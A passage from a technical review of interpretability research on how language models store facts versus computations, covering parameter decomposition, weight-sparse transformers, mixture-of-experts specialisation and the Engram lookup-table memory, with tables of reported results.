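| All components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant components scaled by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
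| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the important components, the network predicts text about as well as it did after an eighth of its training. This compares well with the 10% for GPT-4, because all the layers are decomposed here instead of one, though training may have been more efficient for one model than the other. But if the network learned common patterns before rare facts, much of what the selection loses could be rare facts.

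The third requirement holds only in part. A 20-step search for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant components changed the predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83, but a 320-step search raised the divergence to 40.2, enough to ruin the output. Bushnaq and colleagues would like the decomposition to be more robust, although they do not think complete robustness is desirable.

The network that estimates importance is also much larger than the network it describes. Its dimensions imply that its eight transformer layers have about 400 million weights, and it can read the tokens that come after the current one. Selecting the components that a given text needs requires knowledge. If facts consist in which components act together, some of the information in a short description of the model could be in the network that selects them.

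### Comparison with transcoders

With the same number of active parts, the components preserved more of the MLP layers' performance than transcoders trained in the usual way. This advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders, like the decomposition, for the final predictions. Some transcoders then did better than the decomposition under the conditions they were trained for. The decomposition was more consistent, raising the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 whether it replaced one MLP layer or all four, and whichever activations it received.

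VPD also seemed to avoid feature splitting. When it was given half, twice or four times as many components, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. (The main decomposition had more, by a slightly different count.) The requirement on unimportant components should help prevent splitting. If training replaced one mechanism with a hundred narrow copies, each important in a different context, the 99 unimportant copies could still be switched on during the test, and their errors would add up to a large one.

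Only 2.7% of the components in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest, compared with 57.0% for the transcoders. This comparison is less convincing than the stable count, because the components without a second match include those with no match at all. Two runs of VPD that differ only in their random seed agree rather poorly. The direction each component writes has an average cosine of 0.48 with the most similar one in the other run, and the direction it reads has an average of 0.52. Transcoders trained layer by layer reach 0.81, but those trained for the final predictions reach only 0.44.

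Two components match only if they match in both directions, so their similarity is the product of the two cosines. The measured average is 0.28, which is far above the 0.01 of untrained components but low for identifying the component that holds a certain fact. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the same network may have many equally valid decompositions. If so, a boundary between memory and computation might be real in each decomposition but fall in a different place.

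### What the components do

The components that Bushnaq and colleagues describe mostly deal with syntax and formatting. One in the attention layers is active on the word "it", another on words for times, such as "December" and "2002". Two components together direct attention to recent tokens and are important at over 96% of all tokens. Many components span several attention heads, which supports the view that a head is not the natural unit of a network's operations.

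One case study examined how the model closes the angle bracket in "< u , v >". The model gave ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing one component in the third MLP layer lowered this to 0.243, removing another in the fourth lowered it to 0.158, and removing both lowered it to 0.046. With both removed, the model favoured other closing symbols, so it apparently still represented that something was open but not which kind of bracket. A selection of 14 components was enough to predict the bracket when all others were removed, but not when the others could be partly present in damaging combinations. A selection that still worked under that condition had 158 components.

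The paper's case studies cover attention to earlier tokens, sentence structure, brackets, pronouns and emoticons. They give examples of components that carry out operations, but none tests a component for an arbitrary fact, such as an athlete's sport. The pronoun study comes closest to stored knowledge, since the model has to continue a text about a princess with "her", but the pronoun follows from the meaning of a common word. The paper examines only a few behaviours, so it does not show that facts lack components.

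### Rewriting one component by hand

The team also used a component to edit the model. Six components in the third MLP layer were active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". The aim was to make every emoticon a surprised face by having the model predict "o" next, without affecting colons elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues took one of the six, kept the direction v that it reads, and replaced the direction u that it writes:

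W → W − (u + αe) vᵀ,

where e is the unit-length direction that raises the score of "o" and α sets the strength. The component therefore writes −αe. The minus sign is there because this component's activation on emoticons happens to be negative.

If the layer is treated as a key-value memory, the edit keeps the key and replaces the value. The usual edit to a single fact has the same mathematical form, but it takes its key from the activations that the fact produces, while this edit takes its key from the decomposition. The rest of the network stayed fixed, and the last layer passed on the new value. The edit is therefore a small example of separation by replacement, applied to a rule about all emoticons instead of a single fact.

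The team compared the hand edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. With ten training examples, LoRA disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The team chose emoticons because the model seemed to have components dedicated to them, and calls the example cherry-picked. An editor may not find a dedicated component for most facts.

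### A sparser way to split a matrix

Another group, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), tried parameter decomposition on larger models in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replacing single MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small and three Qwen2.5 models. The original version of VPD did not preserve these models' predictions well enough for a fair comparison, but a version trained to reproduce the replaced matrix's output did.

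Their own method approximates a matrix W by a product AB of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. It chooses them to minimise

E‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero entries in A and B together,

where h is a typical input to the matrix. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. Unlike VPD, the method needs no second network to decide which units matter for an input. Yan and colleagues report that it preserved predictions as well as the alternatives with less than 1% of their data, and that it explained the tested behaviours with fewer connections, including in a model with 27 billion parameters.

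Their tasks were comparing numbers, tracking which person in a sentence receives something, completing a program's documentation, and choosing pronouns, so they too provide little evidence about arbitrary facts. The number of connections also depends partly on the choice of coordinates. A unit that reads from three neurons is meaningfully simple, but the residual stream's coordinates have no special role in the transformer's design, and rotating them would turn a few connections into many without changing what the network computes.

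### Whether a one-off fact can have an entry

Representing a fact that shares no structure with others does little to improve any of these objectives. Suppose a dictionary has room for one more latent, which could represent either a property that occurs once in a thousand tokens or a fact that matters once in ten million. Even if both reduced the error by the same amount when they occurred, the property would reduce the average error ten thousand times as much. Autoencoders also favour directions with high variance, whether or not the model uses them. In one case that Shi and colleagues report, an autoencoder used 593 latents for a region around a direction whose removal barely changed the output, while one trained partly on the model's predictions used two.

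A sufficiently large transcoder could still give the fact an entry, but it could do the same for any other input, so finding the entry proves little. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme version for weights, in which every training text has its own component, built to reproduce the network's output on that text alone. These components would form a giant lookup table that contains no information about how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues rule this out by requiring that unimportant components can be present in any combination.

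The same requirement could also rule out real facts. Suppose a memory is a sum of one term per fact, like the Hebbian stores of Garcia and colleagues, and 400 facts irrelevant to the current question each shift the score of a wrong answer by 0.01, half of them up and half down at random. Together, the shifts mostly cancel, leaving a total of about √400 × 0.01 = 0.2. If an adversary removes every term that lowers the score, the total rises to 200 × 0.01 = 2, ten times as much. The memory would then fail the test even though it works in practice. Bushnaq and colleagues recognise this problem in a theoretical example of their own, and it is one reason they don't require complete robustness.

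The penalty on frequent use does not help with very rare facts either, because it counts uses within one batch of text. If a component serves hundreds of facts but a batch contains only one of them, splitting the component does not reduce the penalty. A component also counts as in use only if its average importance exceeds one in a million, so one that held a single fact and was needed at one token in ten million would count as dead. The automatic labelling would probably miss it too, since it covered only the 10,000 most frequently used components.

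### Components and facts in numbers

No one has counted the facts in the decomposed model, but we can estimate an upper limit. At two bits per parameter, its 28 million weights outside the embedding could hold 56 million bits, or 5.6 million facts of ten bits each. That is about 560 facts for each of the 9,972 components in use, or 144 for each of the 38,912 available. A model this small, trained on ordinary text, surely stores far fewer, but even 1% of the limit would be between five and six facts per component in use.

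Giving every fact its own component would also be a poor way to simplify the network. Each component of an MLP matrix in this model has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers, while a ten-bit fact uses the capacity of five weights. If the network stored as many facts as its capacity allows, the components would contain 768 times as many numbers as the weights they were meant to explain. The description could be shorter if facts shared a set of directions for entities and attributes, but each fact would then be a pairing of two directions, and the decomposition would have to record the pairings.

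Facts could instead be stored in combinations of components. An average token has 205 important components out of nearly 10,000, which allows far more combinations than there are facts. Recalling one fact might then take several components that are also used for other facts, like the three neurons that recognise Peyton Manning in the six-neuron network. Removing any of these components would damage several facts. Memory could still be separated from computation if the components shared among facts were not also used for grammar or arithmetic, but a list of components alone is not enough to tell whether they are.

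The fact stores that Garcia and colleagues built would make a good test case because their contents are known. One could decompose an MLP that holds 16,384 book-author pairs and see whether the components correspond to individual pairs, to groups of books by similar authors, or to nothing recognisable. Assigning different authors to 10% of the books and decomposing the new store would then show how many components the change affects.

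## Training networks to be sparse

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition to untangle a network after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to prevent the tangling instead, by training language models with most of their weights fixed at zero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they found that such models perform some simple tasks with circuits small enough to draw in full. But the tasks were about the syntax of computer code, and none required the model to recall an arbitrary fact.

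### Why fewer connections could mean less sharing

In a dense network, an extra neuron adds one input weight and one output weight for every dimension of the residual stream. With 2,048 dimensions, that is 4,096 weights, so it is more efficient to use each neuron for several purposes. Gao and colleagues limit the number of nonzero weights and widen the network without raising that limit. Only the connections an extra neuron uses then count toward the limit.

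The network that recognises eight athletes with six neurons saves two neurons by sharing them, but it needs 48 input weights and six output weights, or 54 in total. A network with a separate neuron for each athlete needs only two input weights and one output weight per athlete, or 24 in total. Sharing neurons is therefore the better design when neurons are scarce, but not when nonzero weights are.

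Limiting the number of weights also discourages the network from spreading a feature over many coordinates of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call channels. A neuron needs only one weight to read a feature that has its own channel, but ten to read a feature spread across ten channels.

### Training and pruning

Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, and they learned from Python code that other OpenAI models had written. Training starts with a dense network. After every update, it keeps only the largest entries of each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The number of entries kept falls during the first half of training, until about one weight in a thousand is nonzero in the sparsest models. A weight at zero still receives updates, so it can become nonzero again if an update makes it large enough. The models also keep only a quarter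 of their activations at most points in the network.

To measure how tangled a model is, the team wrote 20 tasks in which it must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest circuit that achieves a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%. The circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons and attention channels, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. The algorithm freezes every deleted node at its average activation over the training text.

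The circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Counting edges favours the sparse model, because a dense network connects almost every pair of nodes that can be connected. The team tested whether the model needs these circuits by freezing each circuit's nodes and leaving everything else running. Performance on the task collapsed.

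In a network of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improved both, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and use as dense models of similar ability. One reason is that graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. The team does not expect sparse models to compete with the most capable ones, but hopes to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3.

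### A circuit that closes a string

A Python string must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The model's circuit for matching the marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in three steps.

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP layer respond. One is active for either kind of mark and so detects that a string has begun. The other contributes a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.
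2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query at the last token is a nearly constant positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
3. The head copies the value to the last token. A positive value raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises the score of the single one.

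These neurons and attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, of which this circuit uses nine, so they may have other uses.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one list or two nested ones. It detects open brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close one list when it should close two. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

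The team also tried using sparse models to explain a dense one. It trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models before every attention and MLP layer. It trained them to reproduce the dense model's predictions even when a computation began in one model and finished in the other. The team then changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon had a weaker effect. These tests covered two features in a four-layer model, so they show only that the method can work.

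### Whether pruning finds the model's own circuit

In February 2026, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme published a replication that used short English stories instead of code. The sparse models' circuits had fewer nodes than the dense model's on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models had circuits with fewer nodes. So the main result doesn't depend entirely on counting edges.

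The replication also found that the pruned circuits can misrepresent the model. In one test, the circuit had to perform a nonsense task: output "is" after a sentence about a boy and "when" after one about a girl. The model had no reason to have learned this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about ten nodes. Pruning can apparently assemble a circuit from parts that the model uses for something else.

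Pruning also changed how some of the remaining parts behaved. In the complete model, one attention head attended to the person's name. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every token, and worked only because the remaining value channels responded to little besides names. Another node responded positively to male names in the complete model but negatively to female names in the circuit.

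Another test used sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. Pruning used only sentences about a boy and a girl, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't fit the second name. The complete model was right for 89% of these sentences and 81% of those with two boys or two girls, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong when both people had the same gender.

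*Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi, 2026) reports a related effect in GPT-2, a dense model. After the 30% of MLP neurons with the smallest weights were removed, all 26 attention heads in a well-known circuit for choosing names remained in place. But the heads that should have made the correct name more likely now made it less likely, and accuracy fell to 17.7%.

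Unlike the original, the replication set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their averages. This gave smaller circuits, but the replication's author later thought that averages might have been more faithful. In the discussion that followed, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition reported that the method has the same problem, which is why it tests random and adversarially chosen deletions. Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits fail a stricter standard, under which a deleted node may take any value it has in ordinary text.

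The criticism applies to the pruning algorithm, not to sparse training. It weakens the 16-fold figure, which depends on automatic pruning for all 20 tasks. It matters less for the bracket circuit, because the prediction about long lists came true in the complete model.

### What single weights do

One way to avoid pruning is to study one weight at a time over all kinds of text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for MLP weights in four models. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They then gave those passages to another language model, which wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of when the weight matters, each a short Python function that returns true or false at every token.

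To score a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied. Let L₀ be the loss of the intact model, L₁ the loss without the weight, and L₂ the loss with the weight restored only where the description is true. Then

recovery = 1 − (L₂ − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀).

The inverse is the same quantity with the weight restored only where the description is false. A weight counted as interpretable if recovery was at least 0.75, the inverse was at most 0.25, and the description covered no more than half of the text. A description that covered a random half of the text would fail because it would recover only about half of the effect.

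The table shows the percentage of sampled nonzero weights that passed. The second column of figures uses one new sample of text. The last column requires an average score over ten new samples that is both good and reliably above chance.

| Model | Text used to write the description | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
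| Dense, short stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, general text (Pythia 70M) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The fairest comparison is between the two short-story models, which both come from the replication and have the same architecture. The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which corresponds to the single new sample. The longer paper's abstract gives 12–31%, which matches none of the columns. The figures also vary by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

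Even in the sparse models, most weights have no reliable description, though about a quarter of those with the largest effects do. The dense models' low scores are less informative, because researchers don't expect single weights to be the natural units of a dense network. It would be fairer to compare the sparse models' weights with the components that Bushnaq and colleagues extracted from a dense model.

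One neuron in the code model responds to numbers. It has nine nonzero input weights, and according to the descriptions, different weights correspond to numbers of one, two and three digits, among others. A sparse neuron can therefore serve several purposes and use different weights for each, much as the six-neuron network does with its athletes.

Most descriptions only check whether the current token is on a short list, such as "import" and "from". They specify when a weight matters but not what it contributes, so they don't distinguish a stored association from a step in a procedure. These functions can't express a category such as "refers to a person", but they can check for "Jordan" preceded by "Michael". The method could therefore detect a weight used only for facts about one athlete, if someone applied it to a sparse model that had learned such facts.

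### Facts in a sparse network

None of the OpenAI team's 20 tasks tests such a fact. The model has to match brackets, indent a line after a loop, or predict from a file's name whether a program will read or write the file. In the task closest to a lookup, the model must recall whether a variable holds a set or a string, but it gets the answer from the prompt rather than from its weights. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the program defines it, and a later head uses the name to fetch the type.

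The replication came closer, because its models had to learn which pronoun goes with each of ten first names. At one bit per name, that is ten bits of arbitrary information, about as much as it would take to specify one athlete's sport if there were a thousand sports.

The OpenAI team also added a dense table that adjusts the score of every possible next token according to the current one. The team did this so that the sparse weights would not use valuable space memorising which tokens often follow each other. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. It is a simple relative of conditional memory, the larger tables of knowledge that some language models now contain.

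The string circuit uses nine weights to close strings of any content, but no rule can shorten a list of arbitrary facts. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) found that the number of bits a transformer could memorise grew in proportion to its number of parameters, even when the data had no statistical structure. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues report much faster growth. After an extensive search for good training settings, they found that the number of random facts a model could learn completely grew exponentially with its dimension. This exponential growth can't continue indefinitely for a fixed set of names and a fixed number of bits per weight, because the number of weights grows only as a power of the dimension.

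Gao and colleagues point out that a sparse network can also store information in which weights are nonzero. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, the positions can carry up to 11.4 bits per nonzero weight, compared with the two bits per parameter that dense language models store. Three well-placed weights could then be enough for a ten-bit fact. But the matrix also contains 999 zeros for every nonzero weight. Even if each nonzero value stores two more bits, a sparse matrix needs about 150 times as many entries as a dense one to hold the same facts. Such a network can therefore store facts in few nonzero weights, but it has to be wider, and on current hardware the extra width takes up memory and computation.

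### How much sparse networks memorise

Few experiments directly compare the memory of sparse and dense networks. An early one, *Predefined Sparseness in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2018), trained recurrent networks, an older type of language model, to recite a collection of news text. The hypothesis was that a wide, sparse layer might store more than a narrow, dense one with the same number of weights. One network with sparse recurrent layers and 3.59 million parameters learned 76% of the text, but a dense network did better.

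Milder sparsity seems to reduce performance only slightly. *The Journey Matters* (2025) compared a language model that ended training with half of its weights at zero to a dense model with as many parameters as the sparse one had on average during training. On tests of science questions and common sense, the sparse model scored 42.42% and the dense one 42.45%. *CAST* (2025) reports that retraining can restore both factual knowledge and reasoning after two of every four neighbouring weights are set to zero. However, its sparse models learned partly by imitating dense ones, and from text with more factual content than some of the original models had seen.

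*The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023) found that when weights are removed without retraining, a model's recall of facts deteriorates before its ability to learn from examples in the prompt. *Pruning as a Defense* (2025) found that heavier pruning removed more memorised text but also made predictions worse. *Quantization robustness from dense representations of sparse functions* (2026) found that a network used only to store patterns tolerated a large loss of precision in its weights but failed quickly under moderate pruning.

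These results fit the idea that sparsity impairs a network's memory more than its operations, but pruning a trained network is a poor guide to how one that was sparse during training would behave, because the pruned network learned to store information using weights that were later removed. A direct test would be to train dense and very sparse transformers on the same invented facts and compare how many each can recall for a given number of nonzero weights and a given width.

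### Experts that specialise

A mixture-of-experts model is sparse in a different sense. Nearly all its weights are nonzero, but it uses only a small fraction of them for each token. It replaces an MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. This design suits storing facts, which take up weights but are seldom needed.

*Mixture of Parrots* (2024) found that adding experts improves memorisation more than reasoning. The paper also proves that, with enough experts, the number of weights used per token needs to grow only roughly as the square root of the number of arbitrary examples to memorise. In a dense transformer, the number of weights used has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of examples. Across 41 existing mixture-of-experts models in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), total size explained 67% of the variance in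 factual accuracy, while the number of parameters active per token explained 41%, which suggests that experts not used for a given token still hold knowledge.

If some experts held facts and others performed operations, the router would separate memory from computation by location. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) reports something close to this. A "standing committee" of experts handles words such as "the" and "in", and words that structure reasoning, whatever the subject of the text. Specialised terms from chemistry, medicine or finance go to a changing set of other experts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) also finds experts for syntax, mostly in middle layers, and experts for domain knowledge in deeper ones. It compares many experts to key-value memories.

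Other studies find that experts divide less neatly by domain. According to *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), experts specialise in narrow features, such as front-end web code, rather than whole domains. *RouterInterp* (2026) considers whether a single expert covers several unrelated micro-domains, which would make experts polysemantic, like neurons. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that each domain used some experts more than other domains did, but that some of the sharing of experts between domains came from types of token that occur in all of them.

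The choice of expert is also weak evidence of what the expert does, because a router can select an expert that contributes little to the output. To show that the committee performs operations and the other experts hold facts, researchers would have to disable each group in turn and measure grammar and recall. Gao and colleagues suggest combining experts with weight sparsity, since a model that uses only some of its weights for each token might be able to have more nonzero weights without computing in superposition.

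## Giving knowledge its own parameters

A mixture-of-experts model may come to keep certain facts in certain experts, but nobody assigns the facts to those experts. Researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University instead set aside part of a language model for stored patterns before training began. Their module, Engram, is a large table of learned vectors from which the model fetches only a few rows at each token. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this conditional memory.

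They argue that a standard transformer wastes layers on recall because it cannot look anything up. They cite an earlier analysis of how a model reads "Diana, Princess of Wales". Translated into words, the vector at the last token described the country of Wales after the first two layers, a royal title after the fourth, and Diana herself only after the sixth. Pythia 2.8B needed about as many layers to get from an athlete's name to their sport, which is the kind of result a table could supply in one step.

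### How the table works

At every token, Engram looks up the last two tokens and the last three. It first gives the same number to tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%. There are still far too many possible pairs and triples to give each its own table row, so Engram uses a hash function, a fixed formula that scrambles the token numbers, to assign each one a row in a table of limited size. It uses eight hash functions for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own table, and joins the sixteen rows into one vector e.

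These rows are the same whatever the rest of the text is about, so a gate controls how much of them enters the residual stream. The model computes a key k = W_K e and a value v = W_V e, and multiplies the value by

α = σ(h̄ · k̄ / √d).

Here h is the residual stream, d is its number of dimensions, the bars mean both vectors are scaled to a standard length, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. An entry that fits the context gets an α near 1, and one that conflicts with it gets one near 0. A short convolution then mixes in the values from a few earlier tokens. When Cheng and colleagues plotted α over sample texts, it was high at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and stock phrases such as "By the way".

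The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can work them out before the network starts. It can keep the table in ordinary memory, which is cheaper than graphics processor memory, and fetch the rows in advance. Storing a table of 100 billion parameters this way slowed two small models by at most 2.8%.

The same property restricts what the model can look up. The model needs a fact about John Lennon to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", but his name is not in the text, so no hash function points to his rows. The fact has to come from the other weights unless the model first writes out his name. A later variant, Lngram, computes its row numbers from the model's internal vectors instead of the tokens, which might remove this restriction.

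### Dividing parameters between table and experts

Cheng and colleagues added Engram to mixture-of-experts models. They fixed the total number of parameters and the number active per token, and varied how the inactive parameters were divided between the experts and Engram's table. The loss followed a U-shaped curve as the table's share grew, and was lowest at a share of 20% to 25% in both the 5.7-billion-parameter and 9.9-billion-parameter models. In the larger model, the best division lowered the loss from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109. The models did about as well as with experts alone even when the table held about 60% of the inactive parameters.

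The U shape shows that tables and experts are not interchangeable. It is weaker evidence that tables store and experts compute, since any two useful components with diminishing returns would produce a similar curve.

The main comparison used models with 26.7 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them active, trained on the same 262 billion tokens. To make room for a memory table of 5.7 billion parameters, the Engram model had 55 experts to choose from in each layer instead of 72. A third model kept those 55 experts and had a larger memory table of 18.5 billion parameters. The table below shows some of the scores, in percent.

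| Test | Experts only | With Engram, same size | With larger Engram table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| Facts about rarely mentioned entities (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| Varied reasoning problems (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| Difficult school science (ARC-Challenge) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
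| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| Matching Chinese classical poetry (CCPM) | 79.6 | 87.1 | 87.7 |

The gain on MMLU is 3.0 points, based on the reported scores. The paper's abstract gives it as 3.4, which is the gain on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the test.

### Why reasoning gained more than recall

The memory improved reasoning by 5.0 points but recall of rare facts by only 0.2. If language models store about two bits per parameter, moving 5.7 billion parameters from experts to a table changes where facts can be stored but not how many, which would explain the small gain in recall. The larger table did add capacity, and it raised the PopQA score by another 1.8 points, but the programming score fell. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the model with the larger table needed more training.

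They propose that reasoning improves because the table takes over recall from the early layers, leaving more layers for other work. At the ends of names, the internal vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the model without it. The Engram model's intermediate predictions also approached its final ones in earlier layers. If recall finishes sooner, models should do better on two-hop questions, because Biran and colleagues found that models often fail these when the first lookup comes too late.

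The similarity between layers shows that names are ready earlier, but not that the later layers are then used for reasoning. Results on long texts are better evidence. The team took versions of the two models with equal loss and gave both the same extra training on long texts. The Engram model then found several hidden pieces of information in a long text 97.0% of the time, against 84.2% for the other model, and scored 87.2% against 77.0% at following chains of variable assignments. The answers to such tests are in the prompt, so the table can't have stored them and must have helped in some other way, perhaps by leaving attention free to search the text.

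Another possibility is that the table holds much besides facts. The gate opens for "By the way", which is not a fact. In the main comparison, the largest gain was on the poetry test, where familiarity with fixed phrases should help. Programs and mathematical texts also contain many short, standard sequences. If the table stores these, it is a memory for local patterns of every kind, and some of what it does is ordinary language processing.

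Qu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *NGM*, improved reasoning without adding any stored knowledge. They averaged the input vectors of the last few tokens and, in a few layers of existing models, added this average to the residual stream wherever the two pointed in similar directions, without changing any weights. On Qwen3 1.7B, the score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 26.8% to 33.3%, and the score on HumanEval rose from 59.2% to 63.4%. The PopQA score did not improve on that model, and it improved by at most 0.3 points on the other five. The reasoning gains are small, at about thirteen science questions and seven programming problems, and they can't come from freeing early layers, since the models had finished training. But they suggest that a clearer signal about the most recent tokens can help with reasoning by itself, and Engram supplies such a signal along with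 its facts.

### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues also suppressed the table's output in the trained model and left everything else unchanged. The model kept 29% (on trivia) to 44% of its original score on factual tests, and 81% to 93% on reading comprehension, where the text contains the answer. This division is much sharper than the one Merullo and colleagues obtained, because removing low-curvature components left most closed-book recall intact.

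The team concentrated on these two kinds of test because a network that has always had a table may behave erratically without one, which would make results on tasks that mix several abilities hard to interpret. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about mathematics or logic. Several of the reading tests are multiple-choice, so guessing also accounts for some of the score that remains without the table.

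*Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same test for two released models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, whose tables make up 40% and 28% of their stored size, respectively. The scores, in percent, are for each model intact and with every table row set to zero.

| Test | DeepSeek, intact | DeepSeek, table zeroed | Qwen, intact | Qwen, table zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
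| PopQA | 52.4 | 15.6 | 39.6 | 26.7 |
| TriviaQA | 82.8 | 68.4 | 75.4 | 65.7 |
| Natural Questions | 32.7 | 23.4 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Chinese exam questions (CMMLU) | 89.5 | 81.4 | 88.8 | 84.3 |

Without its table, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave well-formed answers, but many more of them were wrong. Its score fell 70% on PopQA but only 17% on TriviaQA, where the smaller research model's score had fallen 71%. The rest of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is far larger than the research model, so it may have had room to learn common facts as well. A table evidently doesn't stop a model's other weights from learning facts.

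The table mostly contributes knowledge of rare things. In "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one gate had a value of 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". Chen and colleagues estimated the importance of each lookup from the strength of the gate and the size of the row. In one layer, rows used over a thousand times in a sample of ordinary text made up 32% of the two-token lookups but 3.8% of the total importance. Rows never used in the sample made up 14% of the lookups and 23% of the importance. Storing the table at about one bit per number also affected rare facts most. It lowered scores by 6.2 points on the quarter of PopQA questions with the least popular subjects, and by 1.5 points on the quarter with the most popular.

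Engram partly meets the standard of separation by location. Zeroing one set of parameters destroys many facts and spares reading comprehension, but common facts remain elsewhere, and the table may hold useful patterns that are not facts. The standard also requires that damage to the rest of the network impair operations and leave the facts intact. That would be difficult to measure, because a model that can't process a question can't answer it, even if the relevant fact is still stored.

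### Overlap inside the table

Engram separates its tables from the network, but the entries in them still overlap. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 48 tables with about 16 million rows each. Its reduced vocabulary of 99,092 tokens allows 9.8 billion pairs, or more than 600 for every row of a table, and vastly more triples. Most of the pairs never occur, but many that do must share rows.

Using several hash functions limits the damage from collisions. Two pairs that share a row in one table will almost always have different rows in the other seven, so each pair has its own combination of rows even if it has no row to itself. The six-neuron network similarly recognises Peyton Manning by three neurons that he shares with other athletes. The gate also helps, because it can suppress an entry that doesn't fit the context.

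If an editor set the eight rows for "Michael Jordan" to zero, any other pair that shares one of them would lose an eighth of its own two-token entry. The editor could at least calculate in advance which pairs those are, which nobody can do for the neurons in an MLP layer. But zeroing the rows would remove everything they contain about Jordan, not just his sport. To change only the sport, the editor would have to find the right direction within the rows, as in a dense network. The model also looks up triples, so "is Michael Jordan" and "was Michael Jordan" lead to further rows that may contain some of the same information.

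Collisions seem less harmful than expected. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (Lin, 2026) gave the most frequent token sequences their own rows. Early in training, the model predicted better after frequent sequences than after rare ones. This later reversed, and it reversed sooner without collisions. Lin suggests that sharing rows may keep the table from overfitting its training text. As Chen and colleagues note, the change did not lower the loss for a given number of parameters, though the model was small and trained on only 82 million tokens.

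Other successors to Engram increase sharing between entries. TN-gram, which Chen and colleagues describe, builds the entries for sequences of different lengths from common factors and matches Engram's loss with 20% to 27% fewer memory parameters. Another, FactorEngram, stores each entry as a sparse combination of vectors from a shared dictionary. Sharing is evidently an efficient way to store many entries, even after the designer has separated them from the rest of the network.

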